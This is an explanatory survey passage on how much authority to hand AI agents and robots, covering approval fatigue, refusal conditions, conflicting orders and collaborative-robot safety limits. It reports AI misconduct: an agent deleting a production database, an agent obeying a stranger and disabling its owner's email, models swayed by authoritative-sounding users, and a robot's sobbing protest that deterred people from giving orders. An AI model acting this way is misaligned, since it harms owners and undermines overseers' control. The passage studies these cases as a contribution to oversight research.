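By 2026, agents often hand work to other agents, which may hand it on again. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes a way to decide how much authority to pass on at each step, expressed as a number *α* between 0 and 1. At 0, the subordinate agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the subordinate's proposed action with a standard one. Blending makes sense for quantities, such as the size of an investment, but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether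 to delete a database.

The framework has two levels of learning. The outer level sets a weight *λ* for safety in each situation. The inner level searches for the decision policy that minimizes *λ* times the safety loss plus (1 − *λ*) times the efficiency loss, while keeping the probability of a safe decision at 1 − *δ* or higher. With *δ* = 0.05, up to 5 percent of decisions may be unsafe. This limit is much weaker than the Electric Elves' probability of 0, but it would allow an arm at a workbench to move.

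The outer level is flawed because it chooses the weights in the same sum it minimizes. If refusing to delegate brings the safety loss to zero, the outer level can get a perfect score by setting *λ* to 1 everywhere and delegating nothing. It needs a separate measure of how much safety each situation requires.

Sun also divides responsibility for a decision among the agents in a chain. Each agent's share is the authority that reached it, multiplied by the fraction it didn't pass on. The shares add up to the first value of *α*, not always to 1 as Sun states. Suppose a principal passes half of its authority to one agent, which passes 40 percent of what it received to another. The two agents' shares are 0.3 and 0.2. The other half belongs to the principal, which the formula leaves out. An investigation that relied on the formula would therefore overlook the principal, which in this case kept the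 most control. The framework is theoretical. Sun specified tests on medical, financial and educational data but had not yet run them.

### Approval fatigue

Transfer-of-control strategies deal with one decision at a time, but Scerri and colleagues noted that a user who is handed many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. The replies can also get worse. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day, and a person who has approved 40 harmless commands may barely read the next one. The problem grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

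The best measurements come from Anthropic, which makes such an agent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

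An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining their judgment with the check would have added almost nothing. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they may have been less careful than owners would be. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6 percent is so low that manual approval would be a weak safeguard even if owners were several times as careful.

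Anthropic also found that users approve 97 percent of permission requests in ordinary use. This figure is weaker evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to study how many requests a reviewer should receive. A guard program scored 125 coding actions for risk and passed the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until reaching capacity, after which each further review lowered the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 50 reviews, passing on every action let 39 percent of the dangerous ones through, while passing on the riskiest 72 percent of actions let 22 percent through. With capacities of 10 and 25, the best share to pass on was 64 percent.

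The simulation shows that more oversight can make a system less safe, but Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The testers in Anthropic's experiment got worse as requests accumulated, which supports the curve's general shape. However, Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas those testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early on. For reviewers like them, sending fewer requests would help much less than the simulation suggests.

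Turan also had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous. The most pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the most cautious labeled only 45 safe. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than this, but a guard that predicts what a reviewer would want must account for which reviewer it is serving.

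Suppose the person in the earlier illustration is tired, so she reads only half of the requests and approves the rest unread. Her decision is then worth 7 on average instead of 10, because half the time it is no better than the agent's. The agent should now wait three minutes instead of six, for a result worth about 4.7. Waiting indefinitely is worth only 2, so the rule against acting alone lowers the value of the result by about 2.7 instead of 1.5. The rule may also add to her fatigue, since every extra request makes her less likely to read the others. A user who adds such a rule for one kind of decision can end up reviewing other kinds less carefully.

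Companies have started to limit how often agents ask people to make decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. This is close to Horvitz's rule and has the same weakness, because an agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test system.

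Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which an automatic check decides first, and a person takes over only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, the program stops. This saves the person's attention, but a dangerous action that the check wrongly allows never reaches them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concentrates on keeping reviewers alert. It suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. It also recommends reviewers who do not benefit from the output, which is hard to arrange when the agent is a personal assistant.

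Changing what people review may help more than changing how often they review. In Anthropic's usage data, people rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. A plan also lets a person decide on many steps at once, provided that something checks whether the agent follows it.

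## Human orders, refusals and uncertain harm

People in a team give agents orders, and Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey them unless that would break the First Law. To apply this exception, a robot has to predict what will happen if it obeys and if it refuses. In a team, it must also work out whose order to follow, since one person's order may endanger someone else or contradict another person's order.

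*Asimovian Multiagents* applied the first two laws to teams of people and agents, in response to unexpected failures in complex teams of this kind. It implemented the laws differently in two domains, drawing on its authors' earlier research on disaster response and on personal assistants that plan with incomplete information. In the disaster research, human direction had sometimes made a team perform worse.

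### Experiments with a fire commander

*The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues) describes DEFACTO, a 2005 prototype in which one person commands a team of simulated fire engines. Each engine has a software agent, called a proxy, that coordinates with the others. In the scenario behind the prototype, a missile attack on an airliner near Los Angeles starts fires in several places at once. The team must assign engines to fires before the flames spread to neighboring buildings.

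The experiments compared four ways of making that decision:

| Strategy | Who assigns engines to fires |
|---|---|
| Team only | The agents, throughout |
| Person only | The person, throughout |
| Agent, then person | Each agent acts individually and passes on any task it can't perform immediately |
| Team, then person | The agents try as a team and pass on whatever they fail to decide |

Three volunteers each tried the three strategies that involve a person, with teams of four, six and ten engines. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs of 15 minutes each. The researchers counted the buildings saved and compared the results with those of the agents alone.

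With four engines, the agents alone saved about 50 buildings, and the strategies that involved a person generally did better. With ten engines, the agents alone beat every other strategy for two of the three volunteers. When the team grew from four engines to six, two volunteers saved fewer buildings under both strategies that combined agents and a person, although the agents alone saved more. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had concluded that human involvement always helps.

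Schurr and colleagues explain the overall pattern with a simple model. A person makes better strategic decisions than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines at a time. For illustration, suppose that each engine contributes 1 unit of value when the agents direct it and 2 when the person does. Suppose also that a person with *n* engines effectively directs 6*n*/(*n* + 6) of them, which is always below 6. The person then contributes more than the agents would alone if there are fewer than six engines, the same amount at six, and less above six. With four engines, the person directs 2.4 and contributes 4.8, compared with 4 for the agents. With ten, the person directs 3.75 and contributes 7.5, compared with 10 for the agents.

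The model doesn't account for the drop between four and six engines, because it predicts that the value of human direction levels off but doesn't fall. Schurr and colleagues don't explain the drop. Some of it may be chance, since there were only three volunteers and the results are averages of three runs. Every run also started with the same fires, so the volunteers could have improved with practice. The experiments are good evidence that human direction can make a team perform worse, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

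A separate test suggests that some orders go wrong because the commander can't see the scene well. Twenty people familiar with a university campus used a flat map to assign fire engines to two burning buildings. When they then saw the same scene in three dimensions, 90 percent changed their assignments. The test did not measure whether the new assignments were better, but the result suggests that an agent that disagrees with an order should first show the commander what its sensors have picked up, since she may withdraw the order herself.

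### Obeying or preventing harm

Suppose the commander sends every engine to a warehouse, and the agents calculate that a different assignment would save an apartment block. If they obey, they allow people in the block to come to harm, which the First Law forbids. But if they override every order they expect to cause more harm than their own plan, the Second Law would have almost no effect. In a disaster nearly every order affects how much harm occurs, so the agents would obey only the orders they already agreed with.

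How far the agents should defer depends on why the person is in charge. Schurr and colleagues mention that people may have better information or a wider view than the agents, and that people must be allowed to make some decisions on moral or political grounds. The DEFACTO results are relevant only to the first reason. If the commander is in charge because she usually has better information, the agents have a case for overriding her when theirs is better. But if a city has given her the authority to choose whose home to save first, a better forecast does not transfer that authority to the agents. They can warn her, but they need some other reason to disobey.

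Both the order and the forecast may also be wrong, as when the gripper sensor of the workbench arm registers a slip just as the technician orders a lift over her hands. As an illustration, suppose that 1 percent of parts slip, that the sensor detects 90 percent of slips, and that it gives a false alarm for 5 percent of parts that are secure. After an alarm, the probability that the part is really slipping is

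(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The alarm is probably false, but the risk is 15 times higher than before the alarm. The arm could still obey under a rule that forbids only probable harm, whereas a rule against any possible harm would have stopped it even without the alarm.

To overcome the uncertainty, as *Asimovian Multiagents* requires, the arm could hold the part over the empty bench and test its grip again. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, another alarm raises the probability of a slip to about 77 percent, while a clear result lowers it to about 2 percent. The second test causes a short delay but gives the arm a much better basis for refusing or obeying. Repeating the reading with the same faulty sensor would help much less, because the fault would probably recur.

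The research on personal assistants that the paper cites uses *partially observable* Markov decision processes for problems of this kind. In these models, the agent can't observe the state directly, so it assigns a probability to each state it might be in. It can, for example, run a test or ask a question purely to improve those probabilities. The agent can also use the model to choose the right source of information. Asking the technician whether the part is slipping is of little use if she can't see inside the gripper, but only she can explain why she wants the part moved now.

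### Conditions for accepting a command

An agent that refuses an order has to explain why, so that the person can correct either the order or the agent. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Briggs and Scheutz gave a robot an early version of this ability. They started from what linguists call felicity conditions, which determine whether someone can and should do something. They describe five conditions in their Scientific American article, *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

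| Condition | What the robot checks | An order that fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it has a procedure for the task | Weld a joint, given to a robot with no welding program |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to do it | Lift a load that is too heavy for its motors |
| Timing | Whether it can do it now | Fetch a tool while both hands are full |
| Role | Whether its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey | Run an errand for a stranger |
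| Permissibility | Whether the action would break a norm or cause needless damage | Pour oil while standing at a hot stove |

Briggs and Scheutz tried these checks on a humanoid robot less than two feet tall. When a person ordered it to walk forward at the edge of a table, the robot replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot said "Okay." When the person gave the order again, the robot rechecked the conditions and stepped off the table into the person's arms.

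When ordered over an edge, Briggs and Scheutz's robot objected in order to protect itself, then obeyed once it was given a reason to expect no damage. Asimov's laws would have made it obey the first order, because they rank obedience above self-preservation. The robot could detect only hazards directly ahead and could not check the reason it was given. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into a fall.

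Accepting a promise without checking it is tolerable when the person making it is risking only his own robot. It would be reckless if a robot arm were holding a part over a technician's hands and a colleague across the room promised to catch it. A sensible rule might let people waive risks to themselves and their property but not to anyone else, though the arm would still have to work out who bears the risk.

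The role condition covers orders from people who have no authority to give them. Briggs and Scheutz imagine a caretaker robot in a park with an elderly woman who has fallen asleep. A prankster orders it to fetch him a pizza, and a robot that obeys everyone would leave her alone. Checking the speaker's role would prevent this, but it doesn't help when the person in charge is mistaken. In another of their examples, a man who is late for a meeting orders his self-driving car to speed up on an icy road. He has the right to direct the car, so only a prediction about what will happen on the ice can justify a refusal.

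People may also give in to a refusal that has nothing to do with safety. In a further experiment, participants had to order a robot to knock down three towers of cans, including one it had just said it was proud of building. In one group, the robot complied immediately, and every participant had that tower knocked down. In the other group, the robot protested, and by the third order it was kneeling and making a sobbing noise. It would have complied with a fourth order, but 12 of the 23 participants in this group left the tower standing.

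The protest worked without any mention of danger, which is a reason for caution. A robot that can stop half its users from destroying a pile of cans might also stop them from giving an order they have good reason to give. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that how a robot phrases a refusal matters, as well as whether it refuses. A statement such as "there is no support ahead" at least gives the person a claim to check, which sobbing does not.

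### A robot that hesitated between two people

The First Law's inaction clause may also require a robot to intervene when nobody has asked. In 2014, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a small wheeled robot that did this in a simple setting. A second robot stood in for a person and moved toward a hazard representing a hole in the ground. The first robot used an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict the outcome of each possible next move. If it predicted that the second robot would fall in, it left its own route and drove into the second robot's path, which made the second robot turn aside to avoid a collision.

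The rescuer consistently succeeded when one person was in danger. In 33 trials with a second person heading for the hazard at the same time, it saved one person 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It kept recalculating its options as everyone moved and could choose differently each time, so it sometimes turned from one person to the other until it was too late to reach either.

The rescuer saved 22 of the 66 "people" in these trials. A robot that picked one person at random and always reached that person in time would have saved 33. Even with better prediction, two people in equal danger may give the robot equally good reasons to go either way, so it needs a rule for breaking ties and a reason to stick with its choice. But too much commitment is also dangerous, because the robot should change course if the person it is heading for stops safely. Its designers therefore have to decide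 how much better a new option must be before the robot switches.

If a robot can reach only one of two people in danger, it allows the other to come to harm whatever it does. Every available action therefore breaks the First Law, and the law gives no basis for choosing between them. A usable version would have to compare violations, for example by how many people are harmed and how badly.

### Responsibility for what robots do

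The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods argued in 2009 that Asimov's laws wrongly make the robot responsible for safety. In law, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set up the machine badly or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods also noted that robots could not reliably recognize people or interpret their intentions, and so could not be trusted to carry out the First Law.

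Murphy and Woods proposed three replacements. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. This includes preparing for events that nobody can predict in detail. For example, designers can't know when a radio link will fail, but they know that it sometimes will, so they should build in a response, such as having the robot return home. Murphy and Woods also called for safety plans, and for recorders that show what a robot was doing when something went wrong.

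Their second law replaces obedience with responsiveness: "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." A robot might ignore a hacker completely, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. It should also respond to people who give it no orders. A hospital robot that passes a visitor in a corridor should avoid hitting her and perhaps also acknowledge her.

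The third law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and obeys the other two laws. Murphy and Woods were thinking partly of bomb-disposal robots that depend entirely on a distant operator, who may be tired and who sees events after a delay. They compared this dependence to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck. They also allowed exceptions to human takeover, since software may rightly prevent a pilot from pushing an aircraft beyond its limits when there is very little time to react.

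Someone who favors built-in constraints can accept much of this, because deciding who is responsible for an injury is separate from preventing it. The manufacturer may be liable for the arm at the workbench, but nobody from the company is there to stop the arm when the technician reaches across. So a deployer who wants to meet the highest professional standards will usually need a constraint built into the machine. Murphy and Woods themselves praise one called guarded motion, in which a person drives the robot but onboard software blocks dangerous moves unless the person explicitly orders them.

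Their point about perception is also weaker against a narrow constraint than against the First Law. The distance rule for ground robots applies to every obstacle, so the robot doesn't have to tell a person from a pillar. The robot still has to detect each obstacle, and the designers have to choose a realistic top speed for it.

Giving a robot a safety constraint doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. Murphy and Woods observe that organizations commonly blame human error after an accident, even when the machine was operating by itself. If a robot can refuse orders, organizations can also excuse themselves by saying that it should have refused. A good record of the order, the sensor readings and the reason for the robot's response would make that excuse harder to defend.

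"Highest professional standards" is no more precise than "harm," and no program could check whether someone had met them. But the phrase is addressed to engineers and managers, and courts and colleagues can ask them to justify what they did.

### Conflicting instructions from several people

A robot can respond to people according to their roles only if it can tell the roles apart and gives each the right weight. Agents built on language models receive most of their instructions as text, and developers train them to give some sources priority over others. Instructions from the company that deploys an agent typically outrank those from its user.

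In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues tested six language models on conflicts between these two sources. The models did not consistently follow the higher-ranking instruction, even in simple conflicts over the format of an answer. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced them more than the formal ranking did. Newer models may do better, but the weakness is serious for a team because a visitor who sounds authoritative could have more influence than a supervisor who writes casually.

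*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, describes failures in a more realistic setting. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat server, and control of their own computers. Some agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners. One such person asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting the message, so it disabled its own email setup instead. The researchers were looking for failures, so the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often.

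This agent would have failed Briggs and Scheutz's checks on capacity and role, because it could not do what the person asked and had no duty to damage its owner's email for someone else. The case also shows that an agent shouldn't assume a request for secrecy is harmless, since keeping one person's secret may mean acting against another.

If two technicians have equal authority and one orders the arm to lift while the other orders it to stay down, their roles can't settle the conflict. Obeying the most recent order would make the arm change direction whenever one of them spoke, like the rescuer that kept turning between two people. Ranking the technicians by seniority would prevent this, but the junior technician may be the one whose hands are under the part. Designers could instead let either technician halt the arm and require both to agree before it moves again. They would have to make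 an exception when the arm is already holding a heavy part above someone's hands, because moving the part aside and setting it down is safer than halting.

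## Keeping robots from injuring people nearby

A technician who sees a robot arm coming may not have time to order it to stop. A hand that reaches across the bench at 2 meters per second covers 30 centimeters in 0.15 seconds, less time than most people need to react. The arm therefore has to stay within limits that it can check by itself, many times a second. Industrial standards set two kinds of limit. The robot must either stay far enough from people to stop before contact, or keep any contact too light to hurt them.

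### The industrial standard

The second part of the International Organization for Standardization's robot safety standard, ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025), covers two approaches. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. *Power and force limiting* permits contact but limits its force.

These methods previously had their own technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, but ISO moved most of its requirements into the 2025 standard. ISO (2016) still lists the specification as current, though due for revision, and many engineers continue to cite it. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, shows that work on a successor began in June 2025. The successor's title covers only physical contact and the thresholds for what the body can tolerate.

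The 2025 standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether a robot is safe for shared work depends on its task. An arm that moves gently enough to carry a sponge safely could still seriously injure someone if it carried a blade. The standard also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, and not to healthcare or aids for people with physical impairments, so it covers the arm at the workbench but not the dressing robot or MammoBot.

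### Calculating a protective distance

Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to keep at least a *protective separation distance* from the nearest person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) breaks this distance into separate terms for the person, the robot and the uncertainty in their positions. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, the distance is

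*S* = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*ᵣ/*a*) + *v*ᵣ*T* + *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*) + *C*

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed toward the robot, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed toward the person, *T* the reaction time before braking begins, and *a* the braking deceleration. *C* combines the margins for measurement errors and for how far a hand can get past a sensor before the sensor registers it.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 meters per second squared and a margin of 0.25 meters. A robot that moves at 1 meter per second needs 0.4 seconds to brake, which gives the following distances:

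| Part of the distance | Calculation | Meters |
|---|---|---|
| The person approaches until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) | 0.88 |
| The robot continues until it starts to brake | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The robot brakes | 1²/(2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Margin | | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.48 |

Without the reaction time and the margin, the formula is the same as the distance rule that Mitsch and colleagues verified for ground robots.

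A controller can also solve the formula for the highest speed allowed at a given distance. With these values, the robot may move toward a person at 0.56 meters per second from 1 meter away, but must stop at 0.49 meters. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler version for robots monitored by a laser scanner. The robot stops if someone enters an inner zone, runs at full speed if nobody is in the outer zone, and otherwise changes speed in proportion to the person's distance. If the zones end at 0.49 and 1.48 meters, the robot never exceeds the formula's speed limit.

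The distance in the example depends heavily on the assumed human speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites another ISO standard that uses 1.6 meters per second for walking but 2.0 for a reaching hand. Using 2.0 would increase the distance to 1.70 meters. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses only 0.8 meters per second because the workspace was small, which would reduce the distance to 1.04 meters.

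The distance a robot must keep from people also changes with use. A heavier load or worn brakes can lengthen the stop, and a dirty sensor makes the measured distance less certain. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a calculated example in which weaker braking, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower and less accurate sensing raise the required distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 meters. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 meters of the increase. A robot that still kept 2 meters away would be 0.86 meters too close. A humanoid robot's stopping time is even harder to predict because it depends on the robot's balance and where it is in its stride.

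### Limits on contact

A technician who drives screws into a part that the arm is holding has her hands well within 0.49 meters, so speed and separation monitoring would keep the arm still. Power and force limiting lets it move by limiting the energy of a collision. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers convert this energy limit into a speed limit, using the largest permissible force *F* and the stiffness *k* of the part of the body that the robot might hit. If that part behaves like a spring, the speed limit is

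*v* = *F*/√(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ

where *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. As an illustration, suppose that a hand can tolerate 140 newtons, has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per meter and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, and that the arm's effective mass is 10 kilograms. The limit is then 0.68 meters per second. If the hand is pinned against the bench, it can't recoil, so it behaves as though it were extremely heavy and the limit falls to 0.16. The same arm may therefore have to move four times more slowly above the bench than in open space.

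### Control barrier functions

A speed limit prevents the robot from approaching too fast, but it doesn't determine how the robot should change a planned movement. A *control barrier function* provides a way to do this. It is a quantity *h* that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to a person minus the minimum distance. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

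d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *γ* is a positive number that the designers choose. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robot starts safely and always has a command that satisfies the condition, *h* never becomes negative.

At each step, the controller solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted command closest to the planned one. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.5 meters, *γ* is 2 per second, and a person 1 meter away approaches at 0.4 meters per second. Then *h* is 0.5 and may fall by at most 1 meter per second. The person's movement accounts for 0.4 of this, so the robot may approach at up to 0.6 meters per second. If the plan was to approach at 0.9, the controller reduces the speed to 0.6 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. After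 0.1 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 0.9 meters and the robot's limit to 0.4 meters per second. If the person keeps approaching at the same speed, the robot has to stop when they are 0.7 meters apart and then back away.

This simple version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If the person lunges at 2 meters per second from 0.7 meters away, the condition requires the robot to retreat at 1.6 meters per second immediately, which a real arm can't do. Parma and colleagues therefore defined *h* using the smallest distance they predict while the arm brakes. The controller updates this prediction 500 times a second, assuming that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop. If no command satisfies the condition, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

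In a test with a real arm and a live person, *h* still became negative at times. In some of these cases the arm was still moving toward the person because it couldn't reverse quickly enough after she changed speed. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would reduce the problem but also reduce speed. The mathematical safety guarantee they claim therefore holds only if the person moves roughly as predicted.

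### Correcting commands between decisions

Some controllers issue discrete commands such as "accelerate" or "brake" at fixed intervals, and the machine moves continuously between them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer for such *hybrid systems*. It can suppress or delay a command, or insert one of its own before the next command is due.

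In one simulation, a car with a faulty cruise controller had to stay more than 10 meters behind another car. The controller sent a command every second. An enforcer, which could override the controller, delayed the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds until the gap had grown to 100 meters, and later suppressed another acceleration. It also inserted a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds, because waiting for the next whole second would have been too late to meet the limits the designers had set. On average, the enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds to respond to a command.

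For an enforcer to work, it must always have a safe command available. Sarwar and colleagues therefore require every permitted state to have at least one command that leads to another permitted state. As written, this condition is too weak, because "continue as before" counts as a command and is always available. A car 11 meters behind another at high speed has not yet broken the rule, but it may be unable to brake in time. The designers have to exclude such states themselves, which they did in the case study with a curve that gives a maximum speed for each distance. The curve assumes that the car in front never changes speed, and a person crossing a factory floor is much less predictable than that.

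### Shields that always keep a way to stop

A *reachability shield* includes the robot's ability to stop in every safety check. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) builds on one called SARA shield. At every control step, the shield combines the next small piece of the planned movement with an emergency stop. It calculates all the space the robot would pass through before coming to rest, and all the space any part of the person's body could reach in that time.

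Before each step, the shield checks whether the robot's stopping path overlaps the region a person could reach before the robot stops. For example, if stopping takes 0.4 seconds, a hand that moves at up to 2 meters per second could end up anywhere within 0.8 meters of its current position. The shield keeps the robot's stopping path out of that region, even if the hand is moving away. The robot may take the step if there is no overlap; otherwise it carries out the stop that passed the previous check. Since the robot begins at rest, it always has such a stop available. A fuller version of the shield also permits contact at energies too low to cause pain or injury.

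The guarantee covers every movement a person could make up to the assumed maximum speed, so it doesn't require a correct prediction of what the person will do. But it makes the robot avoid many places where the person's hand will almost certainly not go. It also doesn't prevent the person from walking into a robot that has already stopped.

### Predicting human movement

Thumm and colleagues predicted the person's movement from camera images so that the robot could avoid a smaller space. Their model uses the previous two seconds of movement to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, and it estimates the uncertainty of each position. Because these estimates may be too low, they corrected them with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses the model's errors on data it was not trained on.

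They divided each error by the uncertainty the model had reported, and found the value that 99.99 percent of these ratios did not exceed. This value is the multiplier for the reported uncertainty. For example, if it is 5 and the model reports an uncertainty of 3 centimeters for a wrist, the shield must avoid a sphere with a 15-centimeter radius around the predicted position. The true position will be inside such a sphere at least 99.99 percent of the time, provided that new movements come from the same statistical distribution as those used for the correction.

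The data came from Human3.6M, a collection of recorded human movements. Five people's recordings were used for training, half of a sixth person's for the correction, and a seventh person's for testing. In testing, joints were outside their spheres 0.016 percent of the time, compared with the intended 0.01 percent. Because each prediction covers many joints and moments, 1.3 percent of predictions had at least one joint outside its sphere at some moment. The median volume to avoid was 0.09 cubic meters, 7.6 times smaller than if a joint were assumed able to move in any direction at 2 meters per second.

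Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot to estimate how often a failed prediction would lead to contact. Four replays resulted in contact that the shield had classified as impossible. The researchers calculated with 99.999 percent confidence that dangerous failures would occur at a rate of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or just under one per million hours. Without the conformal correction, the bound was about one failure every 62 hours.

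Certification uses the same measure. Robots that share space with people commonly must meet *performance level d*, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, an interview from a sensor manufacturer, says that the previous ISO 10218 often required this level for every application, while the 2025 version bases the level on the assessed risk. The new method's failure rate is just below the limit for level d, but the standard for performance levels also requires protection against faulty hardware and software. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no backup hardware, so it can't meet all the requirements alone.

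The estimate also assumes that a person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, but someone at a shared workbench might be there all the time. If the risk increased in proportion, the bound would be about 26 times higher and far above the limit for level d. The evidence about human movement is narrow, since the data for the correction came from one person and the data for the test from another. Simulating billions of positions can't show how a third person would move after slipping on a wet floor.

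### From pairs of robots to a whole group

Engineers would prefer not to check every possible combination of movements for a group of robots. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, the group avoids collisions if every robot starts safely and maintains safe distances from its neighbors. Each robot therefore needs to check only its own distances to its neighbors.

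The controller gives each distance constraint a *slack variable*, which measures how far the constraint is from failing. It chooses commands that keep the constraint and its slack in balance, so the distance can't fall below the minimum as long as the slack stays positive. Other robots' movement adds a drift to this calculation, which the robot must measure and cancel. At least one robot maintains each distance, so all the distances are safe.

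A person fits some of the assumptions behind this proof but not others:

| Assumption | Does it hold for a person? |
|---|---|
| Every agent starts safely and runs the controller | She may start safely, but she doesn't run the controller |
| A command to one agent moves only that agent | Usually, but not if she and a robot carry something together |
| Both members of a pair have the same distance constraint | The constraint can be the same, but only the robot enforces it |
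| Each agent observes its neighbors' positions and velocities | Sensors measure hers with some error and delay |
| A suitable command always exists, and a robot never has more constraints at their limit than it has independent directions of control | She can make this false by rushing toward a robot or cornering it |
| The set of possible states is bounded, the constraint functions are smooth, and some safe state exists | Her presence need not change this |

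The proof could still cover a person as a moving obstacle if the robot could always compensate for her movement. But a robot that can move in only two dimensions may have to avoid her, a wall and another robot at once, and there may be no command that satisfies all three constraints.

Treating the technician as another robot would be worse, because the controller would then assume that she will brake. It includes a braking distance in each constraint, and for a pair of robots it assumes that both brake. If each robot can slow by 2 meters per second squared and they approach each other at a combined 2 meters per second, the controller allows 0.5 meters for braking, compared with 1 meter for an obstacle that doesn't brake.

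The proof also assumes only that each agent can observe positions and velocities, which leaves a gap. The braking distance depends on how fast two agents approach each other, so its rate of change depends on both agents' accelerations. This gap matters more with people, who can't transmit their next acceleration the way robots could send each other their next commands.

Designers can compensate with a safety guarantee that doesn't rely on the person's cooperation. Each robot assumes that she may move in any direction at the maximum speed, and keeps its stopping path out of the space she could reach. If every robot does this successfully, none will hit her while moving, even if they don't coordinate. The robots still need to keep each other's stopping paths clear, since one may have to brake suddenly when she steps forward. The proof by Guo and colleagues is useful for preventing these collisions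 between robots because all the robots run the controller.

### Stoppages and deadlock

Worst-case assumptions can make a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues compared their methods with ordinary speed and separation monitoring in 15,000-second simulations that used the same recorded human movements. The arm averaged 15 percent of its planned pace and completed 41 rounds of its task with ordinary monitoring, compared with 81 percent and 789 rounds with the best version of their controller.

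The comparison overstates the benefit somewhat. The new controller let the arm leave its planned path, and the arm missed about 7 percent of its target points, compared with none under ordinary monitoring. Another version completed 994 rounds, but the arm missed 37 percent of the points and swung into the operator's workspace. The simulation also used recordings of people, who couldn't react to the arm, so it can't show whether a robot that dodges would unsettle them.

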